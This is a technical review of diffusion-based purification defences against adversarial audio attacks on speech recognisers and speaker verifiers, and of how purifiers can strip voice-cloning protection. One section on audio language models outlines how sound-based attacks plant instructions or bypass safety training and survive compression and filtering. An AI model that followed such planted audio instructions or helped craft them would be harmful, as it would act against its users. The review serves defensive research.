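Two diffusion steps reduce the attack's success rate to zero, which Kühne and colleagues describe as a complete defence. But they count an attack as successful only if the transcript matches the target exactly, so "open all door" would be a failure if the target were "open all doors". They don't report how close the purified transcripts came to the target, and a voice assistant that tolerates small errors might still act on one that nearly matches.

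### What is left of the speaker's words

The drop on clean speech is the bigger problem. Two steps lower the score on long clean sentences from 86 to 65, so about a third of the characters are wrong in recordings nobody attacked. On attacked long sentences, the score rises from 25 to 40, but the starting score of 25 is mostly chance overlap. The recogniser wrote the planted sentence 94% of the time there, and two unrelated English sentences score roughly 25 against each other because they share some letters in the same order.

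By five steps, the clean and attacked scores are within five points of each other, so the attack hardly matters any more and the purifier's own damage limits both scores.

The second step is also a poor trade-off for most users, because it removes the last 1.3% or less of successful attacks but worsens results on clean speech by a further seven to nine points. Someone who receives far more ordinary speech than attacks would probably prefer one step.

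Part of the damage probably comes from the diffusion model. Kühne and colleagues used the published unconditional DiffWave model, whose layers and noise schedule match those of the version Kong and colleagues trained on spoken digits. If it is that version, it was trained on only ten words. The amount of noise matters too. Two steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.017, so a recording whose typical level is 0.05 is only about 9 decibels above the noise before denoising starts. That may be enough to hear which of ten digits somebody said, but weak consonants in a sentence could easily disappear.

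### Using the change in transcript as an alarm

Even if the purifier damages clean speech this much, it can still be used to detect attacks. Kühne and colleagues transcribe each recording before and after two purification steps, and flag it as an attack if the character error rate between the two transcripts exceeds 0.57. This works because purification removes the planted sentence, so the two transcripts of an attacked recording have little in common.

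The detector needs no training, only a choice of threshold and number of steps. The researchers chose both on a tenth of a set of 1,800 recordings, half of them attacked, and tested on the rest. Accuracy was 87% to 88% for the three sentence lengths. The detector caught 94% to 98% of attacks and raised false alarms on 19% to 24% of clean sentences. Moving the threshold between 0.55 and 0.59 changed accuracy by only about one percentage point.

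That false alarm rate is too high for most uses, because attacks make up far less than half of real traffic. If one sentence in a thousand were an attack, the detector would flag more than 200 clean sentences for each attack it caught. The false alarms come at least partly from the damage shown in the table, since the detector flags clean sentences whose transcripts change a lot after purification. A purifier that preserved clean speech better should therefore improve detection.

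The 0.57 threshold suits attacks that replace the whole sentence. An attacker who only wants to change an amount or delete a "not" would alter a few characters, and the detector would be little more likely to flag that recording than a clean one. Kühne and colleagues expect the method to generalise to other attacks because it involves no training, but they tested only one. Detection is also slow, taking 8.4 seconds for the longest sentences on a mid-range graphics card, which is longer than the sentences themselves.

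Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, use a similar signal in detecting synthetic voices. They purify each recording lightly, measure how much the detector's score changes, and apply strong purification only if it changes a lot, leaving the other recordings as they were. The same approach would suit speech recognition. Based on the false alarm rates above, about four in five clean sentences would keep their original transcripts, and only the flagged sentences would be strongly purified.

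### WavePurifier: a separate setting for each frequency band

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WavePurifier*, set out to recover the speaker's words, and their error rates on attacked speech are much lower. Their system purifies a spectrogram and converts it back to sound:

1. It computes a spectrogram of the recording and sets aside the phase, the part of the signal that records where each wave is in its cycle.
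2. It cuts the spectrogram into squares of 256 by 256 values, because the image diffusion model it uses accepts only that shape. If the last square is incomplete, it borrows from the one before.
3. It noises and denoises each square three times, with a different number of steps each time.
4. It keeps the band below 2 kHz from one result, 2–4 kHz from another and 4–8 kHz from the last, and joins them into one spectrogram.
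5. It puts the original phase back, reconstructs the waveform and runs an ordinary noise-reduction algorithm over it.

Guo and colleagues started with a diffusion model trained to generate images and continued training it on speech spectrograms. They also tried squares of 64 and 128 values, and error rates fell steadily as the squares grew. Longer context evidently helps, which makes sense because a spoken word can last much of a second.

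WavePurifier takes the phase from the attacked recording, so any changes the attacker made to it remain. This may do little harm with recognisers that work from the energy at each frequency, but WavePurifier still cleans only part of the signal.

The argument for treating frequency bands separately is that speech recognisers rely mostly on low frequencies, which contain the resonances that distinguish vowels, and that an attack on the waveform spreads unevenly over the spectrum. To find the best diffusion step for each band, Guo and colleagues first used the same step for all bands. The character error rate fell until about step 40, stayed flat until 60 and then rose, for all three attacks they tried. They then fixed the top band at step 40 and tried 400 combinations of steps between 40 and 60 for the other two.

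| Attack | Best steps (low, middle, high band) | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 60, 56, 40 | 0.207 |
| Qin-I (hides the change below what people hear) | 56, 40, 40 | 0.048 |
| SpecPatch (adds a patch to the spectrogram) | 57, 41, 40 | 0.19 |

They used (56, 40, 40) for everything because it had the best average. The low band gets the most noise, although Guo and colleagues also show that aggressive purification blurs those low resonances. The low band may need more noise because an attack has to change the frequencies the recogniser relies on, so most of the useful perturbation is in that band too. The search never varied the top band, and one of the best values lies at the edge of the range, so better settings may exist.

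### How well WavePurifier restores speech

Guo and colleagues paired 100 recordings from TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences of about five seconds each, with common Google Assistant commands as targets. They made 100 adversarial examples with each of three attacks. Carlini–Wagner succeeded 100% of the time and SpecPatch 87% of the time against Deep Speech, while Qin-I succeeded 96% of the time against Google's Lingvo recogniser.

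After purification at the common setting, the average character error rate was about 0.1 for Carlini–Wagner, 0.05 for Qin-I and 0.2 for SpecPatch. Guo and colleagues count a recording as successfully purified if its character error rate is below 0.25. By this standard, WavePurifier succeeded on 98%, 100% and 100% of recordings, respectively, while the simple filters and noise reducers reached 64% at most. The threshold is generous, since it allows almost a quarter of the characters to be wrong, but Guo and colleagues justify it by saying that automatic text correction would remove about a quarter of the errors.

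These figures are much better than those of Kühne and colleagues, but three things make the comparison unsafe:

- Guo and colleagues describe only one set of 300 attacked recordings, so they apparently chose the step settings on the same recordings that they report results for.
- They cut long recordings into pieces before running AudioPure's waveform model on them, on the grounds that it needs inputs of fixed length. The model accepts any length, and cutting through words may have made this rival look worse than it is.
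- They say that WavePurifier preserves ordinary speech but report no transcript accuracy for purified clean recordings, and that is where the purifier of Kühne and colleagues did worst.

In their abstract, Guo and colleagues also mention four commercial speech-to-text services and two real-world attack scenarios. The paper contains no results for either, so it gives no evidence that the method works on a commercial service or on sound played through a loudspeaker. In the closest test, they mixed babble, car, factory and Gaussian noise into ten attacked recordings, and at worst one of the ten failed. This is surprisingly good, because at the loudest setting the noise has ten times the power of the speech, and a recogniser as old as Deep Speech would normally struggle there even without an attack. Ten recordings are also too few to conclude much from.

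A second small test tried text correction on the transcripts of ten attacked recordings made from two commands. Ordinary spelling correctors barely improved any defence's transcripts. Matching against a fixed list of commands raised the rival defences' error rates, because their transcripts were too garbled to match anything. WavePurifier's transcripts were close enough to the real commands to benefit, and its error rate fell to as low as 5%.

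Guo and colleagues didn't compute any attack through the purifier. They say that tracking gradients used up their graphics card's 11 GB of memory, and that an attacker with limited computing power would have the same problem. This reason is weak, because they also timed the system on a server with eight 48 GB cards, where it took 0.58 seconds per recording, compared with 8.9 on the desktop.

### The argument that there is one best step

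Guo and colleagues also argue mathematically that exactly one best purification step exists, but their argument fails in an instructive way.

Let $p$ be the attacker's change to the spectrogram and let $x$ be the total noise variance that the schedule has added up to step $t$, the integral of $\beta$. They want to minimise the sum of two distances. One is the distance between the attacked and clean spectrograms after the forward process. With the same random noise on both, the noise cancels and $e^{-x/2}\|p\|$ remains, which shrinks as $x$ grows. The other is the distance between the purified spectrogram and the clean one. They can't compute this, so they substitute the upper bound from Nie and colleagues, which grows with $x$. The total is

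$$B(x) = \|p\|e^{-x/2} + \|p\| + C_\delta\sqrt{e^x-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}C_s x,$$

where $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ are positive constants. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\|p\|\,e^{-x/2} = C_\delta\,\frac{e^x}{\sqrt{e^x-1}} + C_s .$$

To show that this has one solution, they plot the two sides with $\|p\| = 1$, $C_\delta = 0.1$ and $C_s = 0$, but they miss a second crossing near the left edge of the plot, which must exist because the right side is infinite at $x=0$. The crossings are at about $x = 0.01$, where $B$ has a small peak, and $x = 2.25$, where it has its minimum. On the usual 1,000-step schedule, 2.25 corresponds to roughly step 470. Guo and colleagues report that a spectrogram has already turned into noise at step 400, and they ended up using 40 to 56.

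The value 0.1 is also arbitrary, and the conclusion depends on it. With $c = C_\delta/\|p\|$, $u = e^x$ and $C_s = 0$, the condition becomes $u - 1 = c^2u^3$. Since $(u-1)/u^3$ is never larger than $4/27$, there is no solution once $c$ exceeds about 0.385. In the theorem by Nie and colleagues, $C_\delta$ is at least $\sqrt{2d}$ for an input with $d$ values. If those values range from −1 to 1, no attack can change the input by more than $2\sqrt{d}$, so $c$ is always at least 0.71. The curves therefore never cross, a positive $C_s$ only moves them farther apart, and $B$ is smallest when the purifier adds no noise.

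So the argument gives no reason to purify at all, let alone to prefer one particular step. This doesn't count against purification, because $B$ is only an upper bound. Guo and colleagues drop the formula for their experiments, calling it "meaningless in a speech recognition task", and choose the steps by transcript errors. The evidence for a middle setting comes from that search, where the results were flat from 40 to 60 steps.

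### Whisper and other newer recognisers

Deep Speech is a weak recogniser by current standards, which might explain the damage to clean speech. Tests with Whisper, OpenAI's widely used multilingual recogniser, gave conflicting results. They measure the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words and can exceed 100% when a recogniser outputs many words that nobody spoke.

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Whisper-Medium on Polish or Portuguese and placed the purifier of Kühne and colleagues, with its recommended settings, in front of it. Their attacker has only the public Whisper model, computes the attack on that model, and tries to cause any transcription errors it can.

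| Word error rate, % | Polish, clean | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.6 | 86.7 | 12.5 | 83.6 |
| Diffusion purifier | 23.1 | 51.8 | 29.4 | 54.4 |
| CleanUNet, an ordinary speech denoiser | 10.9 | 64.2 | 14.2 | 62.5 |
| Adversarial training | 12.9 | 44.0 | 16.1 | 42.9 |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 24.2 | 15.1 | 21.7 |

The purifier more than doubled the errors on clean speech and left about half the words wrong on attacked speech. Adversarial training did better on both, though it requires retraining the recogniser. Nafez and colleagues were promoting their own defence, which is also a form of adversarial training, but Kühne and colleagues also found that purification reduced accuracy on clean speech with Deep Speech, so a better recogniser doesn't seem to prevent the problem.

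Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, reported a much better result for AudioPure in front of the smaller Whisper-small. They used LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, and computed the attacks on the recogniser without AudioPure.

| Word error rate, % | No defence | AudioPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.8 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
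| PGD | 61.1 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| PGD with momentum | 77.7 | 27.3 | 16.2 |
| Momentum and gradient averaging | 78.8 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
| Universal sound that mutes Whisper | 99.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Feature attack | 75.4 | 70.9 | 71.3 |

Here purification worsens results on clean speech by only 1.4 points and removes almost all the effect of plain PGD. Much of the difference from Nafez and colleagues' results may come from the recordings, since conditions vary much less in audiobook readings than in Common Voice, which they used. English may also be easier for a purifier trained on English. The Chinese results don't settle this because they contradict each other. With AudioPure, the character error rate is 27.7% on clean recordings but 6.0% on recordings under the muting attack.

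The attack in the last row of the table is the most worrying. Liao and colleagues turned a recording into the internal features of a speech model, changed the features slightly, and generated a new waveform from them with a vocoder, a network that turns features into sound. The result is slightly different speech with no added noise for a purifier to remove, so it already fits a model of clean speech. Ten listeners judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable, and people transcribing the attacked recordings got only 5.5% of the words wrong. The vocoder doesn't explain the attack's success, since speech regenerated without the attack objective had a word error rate of 6.6%. The attack never used AudioPure's gradients or even its output. It falls outside the usual attack budget because it limits the change to the features and not to the waveform, but that matters little if listeners can't hear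 the difference.

### Language models that listen

Some language models now take speech directly as input, and an attacker can use sound to make them follow planted instructions or ignore their safety training. Tests of input cleaning for these models have mostly used compression and simple filters.

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model output the phrase "Hey Qwen". Passing the sound through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs audio, stopped the attack almost every time. Noise reduction stopped it completely when the sound was played through the air, but the attack still worked 70% of the time when the model received the original digital file.

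EnCodec's success didn't last. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that makes its changes inside the compressed representation of such a codec. The attack survives compression because the codec preserves its own representation and discards other changes. Liao and colleagues did something similar to AudioPure. A generative cleaner keeps whatever it can represent well, so an attacker can build the change out of that material.

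Attacks on a model's safety training are also hard to remove. In *AudioJailbreak* (2025), the strongest attacker still succeeded more than 20% of the time after the defender compressed or disturbed the audio, possibly because a language model can comply in so many ways that even a weakened attack can trigger one. *ALMGuard*, which proposes a defence made for these models, likewise found defences designed for older audio attacks largely ineffective. *AEGIS* (2026) compares training-based defences, safety prompts and transcribing the audio with Whisper first, but does not include a diffusion purifier.

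## How has it been used to protect speaker verification?

Diffusion purifiers remove most of the effect of attacks on speaker verification when the attacker does not account for the purifier. In the first published test, though, adding plain noise to the recording worked about as well. Purification is also harder here than in speech recognition because it has to preserve the voice as well as the words.

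### Two recordings, one score

A speaker verifier compares two recordings. One is the enrolment recording $x^e$, which a bank customer, say, made when opening an account. The other is the test recording $x^t$, from whoever is calling now. A neural network $F$ turns each recording into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that describes the voice, and the system measures how similar the two lists are, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

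$$s = \cos\big(F(x^t),\, F(x^e)\big).$$

It accepts the caller if $s$ is above a threshold.

An attacker can raise an impostor's score or lower the real customer's score by making a small change to the test recording. The purifier cleans the recording before it reaches $F$. Ideally, the recording then gets the score it would have had without the attack.

The equal error rate (EER) can rise above 50% under attack. An EER of 92% means that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the verifier accepts 92% of impostors and rejects 92% of real speakers. The EER doesn't reflect one kind of damage, because researchers find this threshold again for each test, while a working system has to fix its threshold in advance. If a purifier lowered every score by the same amount, the EER would stay the same, but a working system would reject more real speakers.

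### DAP, the first diffusion purifier for voices

*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (Bai, Zhang and Li, 2023) introduced DAP. Like AudioPure, it uses the DiffWave network, but it conditions the network on a spectrogram to guide the denoiser on the voice's pitch and resonances. The spectrogram presumably comes from the incoming recording, in which case it also contains traces of the attack.

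Bai and colleagues trained the network on recordings that they had attacked with PGD, whereas AudioPure's model was trained only on clean speech. This may make the network less sensitive to the attack, but it gives up an advantage of purification, since the defender normally needn't assume a particular attack. Training used 100 diffusion steps, with $\beta$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.035. To save time, the finished purifier takes only six larger steps, with variances from 0.0001 to 0.35.

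It's unclear how much noise DAP adds before it starts denoising, because the 2023 paper doesn't give the purification step. Bai and colleagues argue that some step minimises the divergence between clean and attacked recordings. But the divergence keeps falling as noise increases, so the minimum is at the end of the schedule. There the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.91, many times the level of ordinary speech, and almost nothing of the voice is left.

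*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, a 2026 comparison that Bai also led, describes DAP differently. In that account, DAP runs the whole reverse process on the incoming recording without adding noise first, though the reverse steps still add some. Skipping the initial noise makes DAP closer to a trained speech denoiser than to DiffPure, and the theorem about shrinking divergence no longer explains why it should work.

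### DAP compared with plain noise

Bai and colleagues tested DAP on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of recordings from VoxCeleb1. The verifier was ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used embedding network. They attacked it with 50 steps of PGD under an L2 limit and 50 steps of BIM, a similar method, under an L-infinity limit. The attacks were about 40 decibels quieter than the speech, or a ten-thousandth of its power. They added white noise to the unattacked recordings so that both sets were equally noisy.

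The table gives the EER in per cent for DAP trained for 1,000 iterations, DAP trained for 80,000 iterations, and some of the other defences. TERA is a self-supervised speech model that reconstructs the verifier's input features.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| Median filter | 27.9 | 27.6 | 26.1 |
| TERA, one pass | 20.9 | 48.4 | 26.5 |
| White noise, standard deviation 0.002 | 1.2 | 23.2 | 6.6 |
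| White noise, 0.005 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| White noise, 0.01 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| White noise, 0.02 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| DAP, 1,000 iterations | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| DAP, 80,000 iterations | 1.3 | 7.1 | 2.1 |

DAP reduces the EER under PGD from 91.7% to 3.3% with short training and 7.1% with long training. White noise of 0.01 reduces it to 3.7%. The short-trained DAP and the 0.01 noise are within 0.4 points of each other in every column, or about four errors in 1,000 trials, which is too little to call either one better. The long-trained DAP is similar to noise of 0.005, with low error on unattacked speech and somewhat more under PGD. Changing DAP's training length therefore gives roughly the same trade-off as changing the amount of noise.

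Oddly, 80 times more training on PGD examples doubled the error under PGD. This may be because a better-trained denoiser reproduces its input more faithfully, including whatever is left of the attack.

A second set of tests varied the number of attack steps from 10 to 100 and added another verifier, Fast-ResNet34. With ECAPA-TDNN, adding noise of 0.01 gave a lower EER than DAP in six of the eight settings. With Fast-ResNet34, DAP gave the lower EER in all eight, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. With either defence, the EER stayed between 1.9% and 5.0%.

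DAP has a clearer advantage in sound quality. Bai and colleagues measured this with PESQ, which predicts how listeners would rate a recording on a scale of roughly 1 to 4.5. The attacked recordings scored 4.41 before cleaning, 3.12 after DAP and 1.56 after added noise. On STOI, a measure of intelligibility that runs up to 1, the recordings scored 0.93 after DAP and 0.87 after added noise. The recordings with added noise stayed slightly closer to the original waveform, at 12.6 decibels against 11.5 for DAP.

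Five listeners also compared 50 purified recordings with the originals. They heard no difference in 52% of cases, slight noise in 36% and significant noise in 12%. Speaker verification doesn't require good sound quality, but quality matters if the same recording also goes to a human agent or a transcription system.

Bai and colleagues don't say which version of DAP produced the quality scores. If it was the long-trained one, the best sound quality and the 3.3% EER come from different systems.

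All these attacks were defence-unaware, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion. The 2026 comparison discussed in the next section included an adaptive test, but did not apply it to DAP.

DAP did much worse in later tests, even against defence-unaware attacks, and Bai was the first author of those papers too. In the 2026 comparison, DAP had an EER of 1.65% on unattacked speech but 15% to 28% under three attacks of 50 steps each. It did better against the query-based FAKEBOB attack, cutting its success rate from 76.6% to 6.4% at a fixed threshold. In a 2025 test, a DAP model trained mainly on audiobook speech had an EER of 31% with or without an attack, so the model itself was damaging the voices. DAP's results evidently depend heavily on its training data, which is a drawback for a defence meant to work in front of any verifier.

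### Adding a transcript, and working on spectrograms

In *Textual-Driven Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier diffusion purifiers didn't produce good enough audio and used only the sound of a recording, not its text. Their system, TDAP, extracts the text and uses it, together with pretrained audio language models, to guide the denoising. They report that this makes the defence significantly more robust.

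Giving the denoiser a transcript is worth trying because an attack on a verifier targets the features that identify a voice, so it probably leaves the transcript mostly intact. The denoiser can then use the transcript to determine which speech sounds belong in the recording. But the transcript doesn't identify the speaker, so the voice still has to come from the attacked recording. An attacker who knew about the defence could also attack the transcriber, and speech recognisers are easy to fool.

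Bai, Zhang and Li designed a two-stage purifier for speed and presented it at a speech technology workshop in 2024. A waveform purifier processes 16,000 values for each second of sound at every denoising step. The two-stage method instead purifies a compressed representation of the Mel spectrogram, and a vocoder then generates a new waveform. This is faster, but according to *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor*, the vocoder makes the audio worse. A Mel spectrogram leaves out the phase and much of the fine frequency detail, so the vocoder has to generate them, and some of the lost detail may help distinguish one voice from another.

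### A noise level for each recording

Sample-specific noise injection (SSNI) is the method that Sun and colleagues developed for images because no single purification step suits every input.

SSNI measures how unusual an input is by its score, the slope of the log-density of clean data at that point. The slope tends to be steep for unlikely inputs and shallow for typical ones, and Sun and colleagues found that its size grew steadily with the attack budget. A single estimate is unreliable because it depends on the noise level at which one takes it, so they average over all levels up to step 20. If $\|S(x)\|$ is the size of this average, the purification step for input $x$ is

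$$t(x) = \frac{t^* + b}{1 + \exp\{-(\|S(x)\|-\mu)/\tau\}}.$$

Here $t^*$ is the step DiffPure would use for every image, $\mu$ is the average of $\|S(x)\|$ over 5,000 clean images, $\tau$ controls how sharply the step responds, and $b$ lets the most suspicious inputs get more than $t^*$ steps. An input with $\|S(x)\| = \mu$ gets half the maximum, which is 50 steps when $t^* = 100$ and $b = 0$.

With DiffPure on CIFAR-10 images, SSNI raised clean accuracy from 89.7% to 93.3%, but robust accuracy under an adaptive attack (PGD with 20 EOT runs) only from 48.0% to 48.6%. On ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy from 68.2% to 70.3% and robust accuracy from 30.3% to 33.7%.

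The 2026 comparison includes a version for speech, which sets AudioPure's step for each recording from the noise that the network predicts. Its EER was slightly higher than ordinary AudioPure's, both on unattacked speech (2.95% versus 2.90%) and under all three white-box attacks. It was also about 20 times slower, and took longer to process a recording than the recording lasts.

This is probably because AudioPure already ran only a single step in these tests, so SSNI couldn't give clean recordings any less noise without skipping purification altogether. DiffPure's 100 steps leave much more room for reduction.

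### The mask diffusion detector

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MDD*, built a purifier that also serves as an alarm, and that needs only clean speech for training. The mask diffusion detector hides random patches of the Mel spectrogram, each 16 by 16 values, and learns to fill them in. Its forward process is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(x_m + 0.1\,\epsilon\big),$$

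where $x_0$ is the clean spectrogram, $x_m$ is the copy with patches missing and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. An ordinary diffusion model has pure noise in place of the bracket. In MDD the process ends at a damaged spectrogram with light noise on top, so much more of the recording survives. The reverse process also receives a transcript from a small version of Whisper, and a vocoder turns the result back into sound.

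MDD scores the recording before and after purification and flags an attack if the two scores differ by more than a threshold. An impostor's high score should fall sharply once the purifier has removed the attack, while a real customer's score should stay about the same. Setting the threshold requires only clean recordings and an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Bai and colleagues trained six models that hid different shares of the spectrogram and tested them on 1,000 attacked VoxCeleb1 recordings. The table shows five of the models. The share of attacks caught is measured at a 10% false alarm rate, and all figures are percentages.

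| Share hidden | Attacks caught | EER, no attack | EER, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | – | 1.4 | 73.2 |
| 0 | 96.2 | 6.0 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 98.0 | 4.0 | 18.0 |
| 25 | 96.0 | 6.2 | 17.6 |
| 50 | 80.4 | 18.8 | 27.6 |
| 100 | 55.4 | 49.4 | 50.0 |

MDD works well as a detector. With a tenth of the spectrogram masked, it detected 98.0% of attacks at a 10% false alarm rate and 96.9% at 5%. DAP detected 78.0% and 71.7% in the same test, but this was the badly trained DAP with an EER of 31%. Masking itself adds little. With nothing masked, MDD still detected 96.2% at the 10% false alarm rate, and the 1.8-point gap could be partly due to chance because only one model was trained per setting.

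MDD is much weaker as a purifier. The EER after purification is 18.0%, compared with 1.4% for the verifier on clean speech without a purifier, although according to the abstract MDD restores verification to levels close to those on clean speech. Purification also roughly triples the error on unattacked recordings.

Detection is easier than purification because the verification score only has to change, not return to the right value. In the extreme case, the model that hides the whole spectrogram reduced verification to chance but still caught 55% of attacks.

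Simpler purifiers can also be used to detect attacks. The 2026 comparison lists detection rates of 94.1% for MDD, 94.8% for AudioPure and 94.6% for white noise at a false alarm rate of 1%, though on different sets of recordings.

Bai and colleagues call their attack white-box, but they apparently computed it against the verifier alone and tested every defence on the same recordings, so the attack did not account for any of the defences. An attacker who knew about MDD would also try to keep the score high after purification. If that worked, it would defeat both the alarm and the purifier.

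### When the impostor has the purifier

Voice cloning reverses the roles of attacker and defender. Modern cloning systems can produce new sentences in someone's voice from only a few seconds of their speech, and criminals already use them. In one case, scammers impersonated a company's finance chief on a call and got an employee to transfer $25 million.

Some researchers suggest that people add adversarial perturbations to recordings before publishing them, to protect their voices from cloning. The recording still sounds like the same person to listeners, but a voice-cloning system extracts the wrong features and produces speech that sounds like somebody else. A would-be impostor therefore has a reason to purify the recording. Similar perturbations can also be used as attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding...*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) treat a perturbation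 that changes the synthesised voice as the threat and diffusion purification as the defence.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, tested how well protective noise works before and after purification. They used 125 sentences by 25 speakers, three published protection tools and six cloning systems. They kept the 739 cloned clips that at least one of two speaker verifiers accepted as the real speaker when the source recordings were unprotected. They then measured how many of these clips each verifier still accepted when the recordings were protected, and again after purification. Each cell gives the percentage of clones that each verifier accepted.

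| Protection tool | No purification | WavePurifier | AudioPure | Fan and colleagues' purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15 / 16 | 30 / 29 | 40 / 45 | 66 / 76 |
| AttackVC | 11 / 11 | 54 / 51 | 73 / 78 | 75 / 86 |
| VoiceGuard | 4 / 4 | 42 / 39 | 66 / 71 | 72 / 83 |

The protection works on recordings that haven't been purified, but purification weakens it. AudioPure makes most clones convincing again for two of the three tools. AntiFake resists AudioPure better, but a purifier that Fan and colleagues designed to remove such protection gets about two thirds to three quarters of clones from AntiFake-protected recordings accepted. Twenty listeners also thought clones from purified recordings sounded more like the real speaker than clones from protected recordings that hadn't been purified.

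AntiFake's protection was also uneven before purification. At most 6% of clones from the four cloning systems that its noise targeted directly passed verification, compared with 33% to 46% of clones from the other two. This matters because someone who publishes a recording can't know which system an impostor will use.

Some purifiers do not help an impostor. After purification with DualPure, which had beaten AudioPure on spoken digits in the student re-run, speaker verification accepted at most 12% of clones for any of the three tools. For AntiFake, the rates were 4% and 1%, lower than with no purification. Evidently, a purifier can clean a recording well enough for a digit to be identified without preserving the speaker's voice.

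Fan and colleagues found that existing purifiers moved different speakers closer together in the embeddings that cloning systems extract, and moved each speaker farther from their own clean recordings. This probably also helps explain why purifiers raise a verifier's error on unattacked speech.

In another test, the protector adapted to the purifier, using the AttackVC tool and a single cloning system. One version used approximate gradients (BPDA), averaged over up to 15 random runs, and the other computed real gradients through the first part of the purifier. In both cases, the verifier accepted more than 80% of clones made after purification.

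This doesn't rule out stronger protection, because BPDA is a crude approximation when the purifier changes its input a lot, and neither version used exact gradients through the whole purifier. But the protector is in a worse position than most attackers on a verifier. An attacker can keep adjusting a recording until the verifier accepts it, while protective noise is fixed once the recording is published, so an impostor can wait for a better purifier.

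## Is the denoising step needed, or is added noise enough?

In speaker verification, added noise is enough to stop attackers who don't know about the defence, and the denoiser contributes almost nothing. In the one published comparison where the attacker computed gradients through the defence, AudioPure did much better than plain noise. It is unclear whether its denoiser resists the attack or only makes the attacker's gradients unreliable, though some of the figures suggest the latter.

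### AudioPure without its denoiser

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, which Bai and a partly new team published in July 2026, makes this comparison on 4,000 trials from VoxCeleb1. Half of the trials pair two recordings of the same person, and half pair recordings of different people. The verifier, ECAPA-TDNN, has an equal error rate (EER) of 1.25% on these trials. A 50-step attack with MI-FGSM, a variant of PGD with momentum, raised the EER to 69.35%. The attack did not account for the defences.

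The team ran AudioPure in full, then ran only its forward process and passed the noisy recording straight to the verifier. The table gives the EER in per cent.

| Steps | Full AudioPure, no attack | Full AudioPure, attacked | Noising only, no attack | Noising only, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 3.85 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 7.00 | 5.70 | 5.95 |

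At one and two steps, the denoiser lowers the EER under attack by 0.2 points, a difference of four impostors and four real speakers out of 2,000 each. Chance alone could produce that, since the EER of two-step AudioPure under the same attack was 4.70% in this experiment and 5.10% in another. At three steps, the denoiser raises the EER by 0.7 points without an attack and by about one point with it. Skipping the denoiser also saves nearly all the processing time, since adding noise takes the same negligible time at any step.

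As a control, Bai's team tested a third version that scaled the recording down as the forward process does but added no noise. The EER under attack stayed at 69.35%. They conclude that the noise provides most of the robustness. The unchanged EER was almost certain, though, because one step of scaling lowers the volume by less than a thousandth of a decibel.

### What one step does to the attack

With DiffWave's schedule, one step of the forward process gives

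$$x_1 = \sqrt{0.9999}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{0.0001}\,z \approx 0.99995\,x + 0.99995\,\delta + 0.01\,z,$$

where $x$ is the speech, $\delta$ is the attacker's change and $z$ is random noise. So 99.995% of the attack is still there after one step, and 99.97% after three. The scaling would halve the attack only at about step 165 of 200, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87 and has long since drowned the speech. Even then the attack would be no weaker relative to the speech, which shrinks by the same factor.

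One step of noising is therefore almost the same as adding plain noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, an older and simpler defence. Bai's team also tested plain noise, which gave an EER of 3.80% under the same attack. The denoiser also barely changes the noisy recording. On PESQ, which predicts listener ratings, attacked recordings scored 1.442 after AudioPure and 1.437 after plain noise. Intelligibility was 0.871 for both. The ratio of speech to distortion was 12.49 decibels after AudioPure and 12.42 after plain noise, which means the denoiser removed less than 2% of the noise power.

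The scores are probably so similar because a single denoising step hardly changes the recording. A good denoiser could also produce similar scores by removing one draw of noise and adding another, since the last reverse step in the formulas that Wu and colleagues give for AudioPure puts back noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. But if it were swapping noise this way, the ratio should have fallen to about 12.4 decibels when Bai's team ran the denoiser on recordings with a different, slightly weaker noise. Instead, it rose from 13.09 to 13.15.

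The noise does not completely hide the attack, although it has about 170 times the attack's power, judging by the ratios of speech to distortion. The team's L2 attack has a budget of 6,400, apparently in 16-bit audio units, which is about 0.195 on the scale from −1 to 1. That is nearly 20 standard deviations of the noise, about twice the figure for the spoken digits.

The noise probably works because the verifier takes the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, which exaggerates small changes in quiet moments. If the attack has ten times the energy of the speech in some band, it raises the reading there by about 10 decibels. Once the noise is added, the same attack typically changes the reading by less than 1 decibel. Speaker verifiers can also cope with some noise because they often train on noisy speech. Bai and colleagues, for instance, trained the verifier in their DAP tests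 on recordings with added disturbances and reverberation.

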